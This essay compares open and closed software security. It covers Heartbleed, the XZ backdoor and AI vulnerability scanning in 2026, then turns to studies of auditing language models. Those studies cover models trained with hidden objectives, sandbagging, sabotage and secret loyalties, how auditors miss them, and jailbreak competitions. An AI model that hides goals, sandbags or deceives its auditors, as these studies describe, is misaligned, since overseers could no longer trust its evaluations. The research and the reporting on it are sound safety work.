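These figures are close to what the independence formula predicts. If each reviewer had a one-in-three chance of finding each flaw, ten reviewers would find all seven 88% of the time and fifteen would do so 98% of the time. The real figures are a little lower, probably because some flaws were harder to find than others and a group has to find even the hardest one. The experiment is therefore good evidence for a modest version of Raymond's claim, that fifteen ordinary developers together can reliably find all seven flaws even though none of the thirty did so alone.

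But the conditions made flaws easier to find, because the researchers paid people to look, the application was small, and the flaws were of familiar types. The estimate also covers only the seven known flaws, so it can't reveal a blind spot that all thirty reviewers shared.

Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. In an open-source project, the maintainer has the extra work of telling them apart.

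### Comparing open and proprietary software

The evidence is mixed on whether open projects fix faults faster. Hoepman and Jacobs claimed that open-source patches arrive almost twice as fast, citing a 2001 article by Witten, Landwehr and Caloyannides. Arora and colleagues (2010) studied how vendors respond when a vulnerability becomes public, and also found open-source vendors quicker. Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, compared 17 widely used packages, including operating systems, browsers and databases, and found no systematic advantage for open or closed software. The vendor's policy mattered more than whether it published its code.

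Google's Project Zero, which looks for vulnerabilities in Google's and others' products, allows a somewhat fairer comparison because it normally gives every vendor the same 90 days before it publishes. From 2019 to 2021, Linux developers took 25 days on average to fix the bugs it reported, Google 44, Apple 69 and Microsoft 83. The sample included only 25 Linux bugs, and distributors and device makers still have to release a kernel patch before it protects users, whereas Apple can send its fixes straight to customers. Still, the figures suggest that a project without a single owner can write fixes quickly.

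Comparisons of defect density have bigger problems. Coverity, a company that sold code-scanning tools, reported in April 2014 that its 2013 scans found 0.59 defects per thousand lines in open-source code and 0.72 in proprietary code. The proprietary code came from Coverity's customers, who had chosen to pay for scanning and may be more careful than other companies. The tool also counts only the kinds of defect it can recognise, and these may have little to do with security. Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan compared 374,686 ordinary bugs in Chromium with 703 vulnerabilities and found only a weak association, according to their abstract in RIT's list. The files with the highest density of bugs were not those with the highest density of vulnerabilities.

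In 2010, Smith, Meneely and colleagues tried to break into two systems for storing patients' medical records, one proprietary and one open source. They exploited a range of common vulnerabilities that the official certification tests of the time would have missed. Two programs are far too few to rank the two approaches, but none of company backing, public code or an official test was enough to guarantee basic security.

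The evidence on attacks is worse for openness. Ransbotham (2010) analysed two years of alerts from intrusion-detection systems, which watch company networks for known attacks. Vulnerabilities in open-source software were at greater risk of exploitation than those in closed software, and attacks on them spread sooner and reached more firms. This fits Anderson's point that attackers also read the code and Rescorla's point that they learn from patches, since a source-code fix shows exactly which lines were wrong. However, the alerts record attempted attacks, many of which fail because the target has already installed the patch.

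Vulnerabilities in several large open-source projects lasted about four years on average, although Raymond expected testers to pin down almost any problem quickly. Alexopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, measured each lifetime from the change that introduced the vulnerability to the one that fixed it. Average lifetimes ranged from around two years in Chromium to around seven in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, which means that a vulnerability that has survived for years is no closer to discovery than a new one. With a four-year average, half would remain after 2.8 years and about 8% after ten. Meneely and colleagues traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache web server to 124 changes made over 17 years.

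Four years is not quick, but that doesn't mean closed software does better. Outsiders usually can't make the same measurement on closed software, because they need the history of every change to work out when a fault was introduced, and companies rarely publish that history.

Every comparison of known vulnerabilities leaves out those that nobody has found or disclosed, and a larger sample of public records would not fix this. Suppose an open program has 80 vulnerabilities and outsiders find 60, while a closed one has 160 and they find 40. The closed program would have the better public record but 120 vulnerabilities left, compared with 20 in the open one. The real numbers could just as easily favor the closed program. Nobody can count the undiscovered faults in closed code, and those that a company's staff quietly repaired are nearly as hard to count. Researchers could make a better comparison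 by giving equally skilled teams the same time and full access to both kinds of program, but companies would have to agree.

### The shortage of reviewers, and two failures

Widely used projects often depend on very few people, rather than the crowds Raymond wrote about. The Linux Foundation and researchers at Harvard reported in *Census II* (2022) that, in one of their datasets, 136 developers had written more than 80% of the code added to the 50 most-used packages. Those packages run in a huge number of products, but most product makers don't read the code, though they could.

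Many of the people who do the work aren't paid for it. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers on behalf of business customers, 60% of maintainers described their work as unpaid. Tidelift has an obvious interest in publicising this, and its respondents may not be typical. A 2020 survey of contributors by the Linux Foundation and Harvard found that many did have employers who paid for their time, but they spent only a little over 2% of it on security. Reading old code for faults is dull, and people working for nothing can hardly be blamed for preferring to write something new. (AI tools began to change the supply of reviewers in 2026, with mixed results for the maintainers.)

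OpenSSL was an extreme case. By 2014 a large share of the world's secure websites relied on it, yet the project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. In 2012 it had released a version with a flaw later named Heartbleed. The flaw was in a feature that let one computer check that another was still connected by sending a short message and asking for it back. The sender also stated the message's length, which OpenSSL didn't verify. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive the rest from the server's memory, which might include passwords or the site's secret keys.

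A volunteer had written the code, and one OpenSSL developer had reviewed it and missed the mistake. After that, apparently, hardly anybody looked. When people did look, the fault was easy enough to find that a Google engineer and a Finnish security company, Codenomicon, each found it independently in the spring of 2014. Heartbleed is thus weak evidence against Raymond's claim that bugs are shallow if enough people look, but strong evidence against assuming that enough people will look. The case doesn't favor corporate development much either, because large companies with paid security staff and full access to the source had built OpenSSL into their own products and missed the fault too. Several of them began funding OpenSSL after the disclosure.

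The backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include, came from a different failure. Lasse Collin had maintained the tools for years as an unpaid hobby. From 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan sent him useful improvements. Other accounts, which in hindsight look like part of the same scheme, complained that he was too slow and pressed him to share control. Collin made Jia Tan a co-maintainer. In February and March 2024 Jia Tan released two versions with a hidden backdoor that would let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected servers.

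Hoepman and Jacobs had listed this danger among the arguments against open source. Their example was a 2003 attempt to slip a backdoor into the Linux kernel, disguised as a harmless error check. The kernel's developers discovered it. Hoepman and Jacobs replied that the problem lay in careless project management rather than in publishing the code. That reply works less well for XZ, because the attacker had become one of the project's managers. Raymond's system sends everyone's contributions to a small trusted core, and has no obvious defence against a hostile member of that core. Jia Tan also hid the malicious code inside what looked like test data and put the script that activated it only in the packaged releases, so people who read the public repository would not have seen the whole attack.

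Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who also works on the open-source database PostgreSQL, was running speed tests when he noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on 29 March 2024, before most Linux users had received the versions with the backdoor. He had no role in the XZ project, and access to its source code helped him work out what the program was doing. But he investigated because of the delay, so he might have missed a backdoor that ran faster.

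## What happened in 2026 when AI tools reviewed open-source code

Freund found the XZ backdoor because he had the time and curiosity to investigate a half-second delay. In 2026 that kind of scrutiny became much cheaper, because AI models could read through a large program and point out likely vulnerabilities for little more than the cost of the computing. This was an unplanned test of the many-reviewers argument. If plenty of capable people had already been reading public code, the models should have found few new vulnerabilities.

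AI tools found many flaws in open-source code in 2026. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release publicly. Anthropic itself also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to *Исследователи пытаются понять, сколько уязвимостей обнаружила Claude Mythos* (2026), a report in the Russian magazine Хакер, the early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. These ages are less damning than they sound, because companies naturally publicise the extremes. At the four-year average lifetime that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured, about one flaw in 850 would survive for 27 years, so a scan that finds thousands should turn up a few that old.

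The numbers are harder to dismiss, especially for the Linux kernel, which was Raymond's main evidence. In mid-October, OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the kernel for bugs. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the model found 2,300 candidate bugs, of which OpenAI reproduced 1,700. OpenAI ended up with 948 working attacks that give an ordinary user account full control of a standard desktop system. The run cost about $1.2 million, or a little under $1,300 per attack. These are OpenAI's own figures. But people were clearly examining the kernel too, since other contributors patched more than 100 other bugs of the same type during the ten-day scan.

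### From candidate to patch

Anthropic's open-source scans are easier to follow than OpenAI's because the company keeps a public dashboard. The count starts with candidates, which are all the crashes and suspected vulnerabilities that a Claude model finds. Anthropic passes some of them to one of six outside security firms, whose researchers reproduce the problem, decide whether it is real and how serious it is, and write a report for the project's maintainers. It sends others to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for everything. The maintainers then have to respond, write a fix and release it. The count ends there, although users are not safe until they install the fix.

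The May figures in the table come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a mailing-list post by an Oracle engineer, and from Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026). The last row is calculated by subtraction.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
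| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported issues that had been patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog still grew, because about 21 issues were reported each day and only about 3 were patched. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down.

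By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about a sixth of the total, and judged 94.2% of them real. That percentage is less impressive than it looks because it includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers probably won't fix, and it excludes the 3,225 reports that went out unchecked. In October, Anthropic had put the number of unchecked reports at nearly 5,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the number then fell because many reports turned out to duplicate others that the company had sent.

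Claude also tends to overrate the severity of what it finds. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

In November, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counted only 217 fixes where the dashboard had 629. He used the ledger, a list on the same site with a line for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Of its 7,349 lines, he classed 1,654 as duplicates, 419 as withdrawn, 193 as not yet reported, 4,866 as reported and 217 as fixed. The last two categories total 5,083, close to the dashboard's count of 5,087 reports, so the two counts differ substantially only in the number of fixes.

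Delay probably accounts for part of the gap. Anthropic doesn't reveal which project a finding concerns until the disclosure window closes, and its policy mentions a 45-day wait after a patch, as Garrity (2026) noted in June in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. A flaw patched in mid-October could therefore count on the dashboard but not yet appear as fixed in the ledger. Delay doesn't easily explain the rest of the gap. The dashboard already had 421 patches when Garrity checked it around the start of September, and most of those should have become visible by November, but the ledger's count of fixes rose only from 202 to 217. Extensions to the waiting period might explain this, or Anthropic may keep the ledger badly. Either way, maintainers had fixed somewhere between 4% and 12% of what Anthropic reported to them.

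The security writer Bruce Schneier had found the low patch numbers odd from the start. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he objected that the company was asking for trust while withholding details. The ledger partly addresses this objection. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a sort of fingerprint of the full description. Anyone can later check the description against the hash, so the company can't quietly rewrite a finding. But outsiders can't use it to tell whether the tens of thousands of unreviewed candidates are real.

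### What curl's maintainers received

The curl project gives a better idea of what lies behind such totals. curl is a program and library for transferring data over the internet, and it runs in practically every phone, car and games console. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), counted 176,000 lines of code. The current version contains work by 573 people, and 1,465 have contributed over the years. Paid auditors and automatic testing tools had also checked the code many times, so if having many reviewers makes bugs easy to find anywhere, it should have done so here.

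AI tools from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in the eight to ten months before May. Probably a dozen or more of those bugs were vulnerabilities that got CVE numbers.

Mythos scanned curl next. Stenberg had signed a contract for access but never received it, and someone else ran the scan and sent him the results on 6 May. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already covers, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing, though he thinks AI tools in general find far more flaws than older code scanners did. He acknowledged that comparing Mythos with the earlier tools is a bit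 unfair, because they had already found the easy bugs.

Meanwhile, other people were scanning curl too. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that by early summer the project was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The invented reports of earlier years had almost stopped, but he found the new ones harder to handle. A maintainer can reject nonsense quickly, but when a report is long, detailed and plausible, somebody has to verify it, trace when the bug was introduced, write a patch and draft an advisory. Stenberg was spending nearly all his days on this work, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

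In late October curl joined OSS Scanner, a service that lets projects ask Anthropic to scan their code. On 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Some press coverage used figures from earlier in the review, when the team had confirmed six. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the final verdicts: 5 low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, 3 reports that weren't bugs at all, and 1 report whose advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

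Of the 45 reports, 41 identified something worth fixing, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. The curl project had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which lowers that percentage a little. Users had never run into most of the problems, such as those involving strange combinations of options. Some of the suggested patches were almost right, but more often a person had to write the fix. Stenberg said curl may reconsider taking part if future batches are this trivial.

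By then the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 published in its whole history up to early May. But as of early summer, none since October 2023 had been high-severity. Perhaps decades of careful work had removed the dangerous faults and left many minor ones. Nobody can rule out a serious fault that both people and AI tools have missed.

On 26 October curl also began requiring people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public. It had previously handled all such reports privately. Stenberg hopes that strangers will help judge the reports and check the fixes, so in effect he is asking Raymond's crowd to take over some of the sorting. Attackers can also read the reports before a fixed version comes out, which he regrets but sees no way to avoid.

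### More reports, the same few people

OpenSSL has the same problem. A member of the project wrote in Infosecurity Magazine that the project's security address received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now gets as many as 70. Of just over 400 vulnerability reports in twelve months, 43 led to a CVE. The others took about as much expert attention, and sometimes more, because it's often harder to prove that a flaw can't be exploited than to confirm that it can.

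Some organisations stopped paying bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report faults. curl ended its bounty early in the year because the money was attracting careless and even fabricated reports. Google suspended the bounty for its own open-source software from 1 October and will reconsider it in early 2027, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. curl's experience suggests that ending payments has a limited effect, since the number of reports kept rising afterwards.

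Many of the reports also repeat each other. Torvalds complained that the Linux security mailing list had become almost unmanageable because different people were using the same tools to find the same bugs. Runs of one model tend to miss the same bugs, and as more people run it, maintainers get more copies of the same report. Stenberg noticed that AI tools had found many new instances of familiar mistakes in curl, but no new kind of mistake.

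Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others gave $12.5 million to two security programmes at the Linux Foundation, partly to help maintainers handle reports, according to ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports*. OpenAI's scan of the kernel cost about a tenth of that amount over ten days.

GitHub and its parent company Microsoft tried sending fewer, better reports. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects. A Microsoft model did the scanning, and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that each problem was real and worked out a fix. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99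 problems by 15 November and released 14 of those fixes.

That is 56%, compared with at most 12% for Anthropic's reports. The comparison favors the pilot, since all six projects already had support from a GitHub security fund and presumably wanted the help. Still, the difference is large, and one maintainer gave a believable reason for it. He said that before the pilot, just reading and understanding a security report took him half an hour to an hour. At that rate, reading Anthropic's 5,087 reports would take roughly 2,500 to 5,000 hours, not including time spent on fixes.

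But careful checking also takes up skilled people's time. The Microsoft team spent about two days on each project, and at that rate one such team would need more than five years to check the 680 projects on Anthropic's dashboard. Other groups have saved some of that effort. The security company Trail of Bits sends maintainers finished code changes along with its findings, and by late June they had closed 19 of its 51 public bug reports with a fix, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). The security team at the Apache Software Foundation, which looks after hundreds of projects, wrote down in advance which parts of each project an attacker could plausibly reach. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports that this made scans about a fifth cheaper and kept irrelevant findings away from maintainers.

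### What the tools found in closed code

Closed code is probably just as full of faults, in which case none of this counts against openness. Anthropic's Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, while Anthropic's own scanning of open-source code found 5,500 between April and October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. We can't tell from these totals which kind of code is worse, because the partners' number comes from a survey, each company verified its own findings, and we can't work out a rate without knowing how much code they scanned. Much of what companies run is also open source underneath. Still, the partners' total makes it hard to believe that paid employees had already found most of the faults in their own products.

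Microsoft published a little more about Windows. Its scanner found 16 vulnerabilities, four critical, which the company patched in April and May. iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* notes that Microsoft did not say how many candidate flaws it had to review to find them. Outsiders could roughly estimate that number for an open-source project by running their own scan.

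Companies seem to fix vulnerabilities faster than open-source projects do. In a passage quoted by Shostack + Friends, Anthropic said that customers had used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. At the time, open-source projects had patched 97 of the flaws it had reported to them. Anthropic said this was because the companies were mostly fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Microsoft (2026) similarly stresses that every finding in Windows has an owner and a monthly update that can include the fix.

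Firefox's code is public, but its maker, Mozilla, pays people to work on it. Techzine reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities for a single version of the browser while testing Mythos. This is only one case, but it suggests that paid staff fix vulnerabilities quickly whether or not outsiders can read the code.

Some projects have responded to the flood by refusing all outside contributions to avoid AI-generated ones, according to Mark Ryland of Amazon's cloud business. These projects have given up some of the crowd's help, but anyone, including attackers, can still read and scan their code.

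### Was anybody looking?

The security blog Open Source Security concludes from the scans that nobody was looking at the code, because anyone who had looked would have found vulnerabilities everywhere. This is roughly right for a lot of neglected software, but too strong for curl and the Linux kernel, where people had been finding and fixing bugs for decades. Those projects didn't have enough people with the skill and patience to check every unusual path through hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and it's doubtful that any project, open or closed, ever did.

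Supporters of openness can reply that the scans happened only because the code was public. Anthropic could scan more than 1,000 projects without negotiating access to each one. OpenAI, Trail of Bits and many independent researchers could do the same and check each other's results. By contrast, Microsoft decides who sees the Windows source code, and everyone else has to work from the finished program.

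These arguments are compatible, since one is about the past and the other about what became possible in 2026. Public code had far fewer careful readers than Raymond's slogan suggests, but because it was public, it could get more once AI tools made code easier to read. The tools could not give more time to the people who decide on fixes. Torvalds had thought finding a problem was the harder part, but a maintainer in the GitHub pilot now says that finding vulnerabilities is no longer the bottleneck, and that fixing them depends on maintainers' limited time.

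### From a public fix to an attack

Attackers can use the same tools while fixes wait. They can search for unknown flaws, but as Rescorla warned, a published fix saves them most of that work. An attacker can now give the changed lines to a model, ask what input would have triggered the old behaviour, and have the model write an attack and test it on an unpatched copy. There may be little code to examine, as the fix for one Linux vulnerability this autumn was only four lines long.

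Turning a recently disclosed software flaw into a working attack used to take a specialist. In June, Anthropic's security team reported that Mythos Preview had done this within hours for flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel, at about $2,000 per attack, according to Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. Windows is closed-source, so keeping the source secret doesn't prevent such attacks. Attackers can compare the program before and after an update, although this reveals less than an open-source project's list of changed lines with a programmer's explanation.

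Open projects often agree to keep a vulnerability quiet until a fixed version is ready, but this is harder for them because much of their work is visible before they announce anything. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents are undermining these agreements by piecing together an attack from the public clues. He wants projects to patch and release faster.

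The four-line Linux fix shows how slow the process still is. An Anthropic researcher reported the flaw, which can let an attacker take over certain servers without logging in. It had been in the kernel since version 4.4, released in 2016. The kernel's developers had published corrected versions by mid-October, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the main companies that package Linux for customers, still listed their systems as vulnerable. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers reachable through the network feature that the attack uses, and saw suspicious scanning that looked like a search for this bug. In early November Hackaday had not yet seen mass attacks, and thought the flaw might be harder to exploit than its severity score implied.

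Garrity told the Open Source Security (2026) podcast that the number of catalogued vulnerabilities rose sharply in the first half of 2026, but the number that attackers used did not grow from the year before. Most of the new finds may be as harmless in practice as those in curl, or attackers may have been slower than defenders to adopt AI tools. His figures stop at the end of June, more than three months before the Linux fix came out.

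## Experiments on how much access a reviewer needs to find faults in a model

The AI tools that searched curl and the Linux kernel for faults in 2026 could read the source code, but reviewers of a language model have no equivalent. Nobody can count the real faults these reviewers miss, so researchers have planted faults in models and counted how many an auditor finds with different kinds of access.

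*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sends questions and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible word. White-box access covers everything inside the model and lets the evaluator fine-tune it. Access to training data, source code and company documents is separate, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls it "outside-the-box" access. Open weights give anyone white-box access, while customers of a closed model usually have only black-box access.

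### Games with planted faults

In March 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who didn't know what it was, to investigate. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means seeking a high score from the system that grades a model's answers instead of giving the user a good answer. The researchers taught the model this objective partly through documents that described the behaviour, then trained it not to reveal the objective when questioned.

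Three of the four teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Their methods included searching the training data and using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal numbers into recognisable concepts. The team that failed had only the interface, while success came with access to the weights and the training data, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

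This result favors openness, but it comes from only one game. The losing team lacked both the weights and the data, so we can't tell which of them it needed. If one of the four teams was going to fail regardless of its access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the interface team. The only model in the game had a hidden objective, so we also can't tell how often auditors would report one in a model that had none.

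Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested for false alarms in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A sandbagging model hides how capable it is during a test. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, prepared two sandbagging models and three harmless ones, and a separate team of auditors had to tell them apart. The auditors spent 160 person-hours, about a working week each, and could examine the models' internals as well as question them. They judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. Random guessing would probably have done better. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models, they got two right.

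Fine-tuning was more useful than that score suggests. Training on a single correct answer restored the hidden ability in every sandbagging model. It also improved some harmless models, so improvement alone didn't show that a model was sandbagging. But an evaluator who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be doesn't need to know whether it was sandbagging. The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers trained the models specifically to fool auditors. A model that started sandbagging without being deliberately trained to might be easier or harder to catch.

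Auditors did much better when the models hadn't been trained to conceal what they were doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human auditor with an AI assistant examined five models, identified all three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and cleared the two harmless ones. A clean audit is therefore decent evidence that a model isn't an open saboteur, but much weaker evidence that nobody has trained it to deceive its auditors.

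### Automated auditors

Human auditors are expensive and can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, but automated auditors can. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced three AI auditors, one of which found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger test. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They trained each version not to confess. The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It had 16 attempts at each version with each set of tools, with up to ten guesses per attempt.

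With an ordinary chat, the auditor found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model being tested. Tools that read or altered the internals raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made results slightly worse on the models trained most thoroughly against confessing.

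The extra information hurt because the auditor tended to follow false leads from noisy tools and ask fewer questions of its own. Sometimes the internals did contain the answer. In 16 attempts on a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the auditor succeeded once by chatting, eight times with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 times with the better prompting tools. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that reading a model's internals worked better than plain questioning, but not as well as more elaborate prompting.

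A customer's access may still not be enough. Some of the successful prompting tools need more control over the model's input than a chat window gives, and the owner of a closed model can withhold that control. Haiku is also a fairly weak auditor by current standards, and a stronger one might make better use of the internals.

Still, auditors can find many faults through an interface, including ones that nobody planted. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an automated auditor that held test conversations with 14 leading models and drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse.

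Checking a model's training data can reveal faults that talking to the model doesn't. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors who could only query a model missed a loyalty planted in it unless they already knew whom it served, while a check of the training data turned up suspicious examples. Outsiders can check training data only if the model is fully open, and searching everything a large model was trained on takes much more work than searching the examples used to fine-tune it.

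### How much each kind of access adds

The planted-fault games mostly compare a few combinations of access. Goyal and colleagues set three tasks and varied access more finely, along with the number of questions an auditor could ask and the size of the program that analysed the answers.

For the fairness task, the auditor had to estimate how differently a small model treated two groups of people. Asking the model more questions helped a lot, while seeing inside it barely helped. This makes sense because the unfairness is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which anyone can estimate by collecting enough outputs.

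In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. An auditor that saw only the final answers did no better than chance, however many questions it asked. Each deeper level of access generally helped, presumably because it is harder to fake a consistent set of internal numbers than to fake an answer. Of the three tasks, this one is the most relevant to whether a company's interface gives honest results, although the models were tiny and the researchers invented the cheating.

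The remaining task was to detect lies told by four open-weight language models. A detector's score was how often it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On average, a detector with 3,000 example conversations but no access to the model's internals scored 0.90. One with only 100 examples and access to a single internal layer, the one nearest the output, scored 0.92. With both the 3,000 examples and that layer, the score rose to 0.98, and further layers added 0.01 or less each. A company could therefore provide most of the benefit by revealing one layer instead of publishing the whole model.

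These detectors had learned to spot one kind of lie. On kinds they hadn't trained on, the average score with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some models and lies it was close to guessing. More access or more examples sometimes lowered these scores, perhaps because the detectors became too specialised. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, described the same difficulty with safety tests in general in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). He said it is very hard to conclude much from test results about how a model will behave outside the settings in which researchers tested it.

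### Whether closed models can support scientific claims

Besides finding faults, researchers can use access to a model to establish things about it that other people can rely on and check. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that closed models are generally unsuitable for this, for three reasons.

The owner of a closed model can alter or retire it, so a test result holds only for the version tested. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's performance at recognising prime numbers varied by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

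Researchers also can't tell which part of a commercial product they are testing. It may include hidden instructions, filters, web search and several models, and any of these might cause the behaviour, a problem Jasser had with the Kimi app. The interface also leaves out information needed to answer some questions. To know how confident a model is in a diagnosis, a researcher needs the probabilities it calculated, and asking it to state a percentage is no substitute. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) report in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that researchers couldn't compute some standard measures of accuracy for GPT-4 as a safety filter because its interface didn't return the probability scores.

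The table gives Michaelov and colleagues' verdicts for different research aims. "In principle" means the owner would first have to fix some of these problems.

| Research aim | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some model can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Produce a solution that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | In principle | Yes |
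| Compare models | In principle | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from inputs and outputs | In principle | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's internals | No | Sometimes |

The exceptions matter a good deal for safety. A single instance of dangerous advice from a closed model shows that the model can give it, even if the next version behaves differently. A mathematical proof is equally valid whichever model wrote it. Researchers who study how AI affects people should usually study the products people use, most of which are closed. They shouldn't test a downloaded model instead and assume that millions of ChatGPT users have the same experience.

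A model may do well on a test because the test was in its training data, and a reviewer with open weights still needs the data to check whether it was. Michaelov and colleagues therefore prefer fully open models such as Pythia and OLMo, which come with their training data and with copies saved at different stages of training.

Much of the case Michaelov and colleagues make against closed models is about how companies run their services today. They acknowledge that a company could keep old versions available, return full probabilities and let researchers switch off the filters, but they know of no company that keeps old versions available with suitable guarantees. Their argument is therefore stronger against current closed models than against closed models in general.

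### Inviting reviewers in

A company that keeps its model closed can still invite the public to test it. In February 2025 Anthropic ran an open test of a new safeguard and offered rewards to anyone who got past it. It reported 339 participants and more than 300,000 conversations. Four people got through all eight stages, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou and colleagues describe a larger competition held the same year, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 30.

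These competitions make good use of Raymond's crowd. Only about 1% of Anthropic's participants fully succeeded, so a panel of ten similar people would have had roughly an 11% chance of including anyone who did. The crowd also tested the safeguards around the model, which people with only the weights can't do. But Anthropic chose what to test and when to stop.

People who test a company's model without an invitation take more of a risk, because terms of service often forbid attempts to defeat safeguards. A researcher who finds a serious fault that way could lose their account or be sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that companies promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith and disclose what they find responsibly. It also suggested letting independent bodies help decide who gets access, so that companies couldn't just favour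 friendly researchers. A voluntary promise protects testers only at companies that make it. People who test downloaded weights on their own computers have no account to lose, though a licence may still restrict them.

Companies also hire specialist evaluators or arrange tests with them before a release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues report that two evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The auditors in the sandbagging game failed despite having more time.

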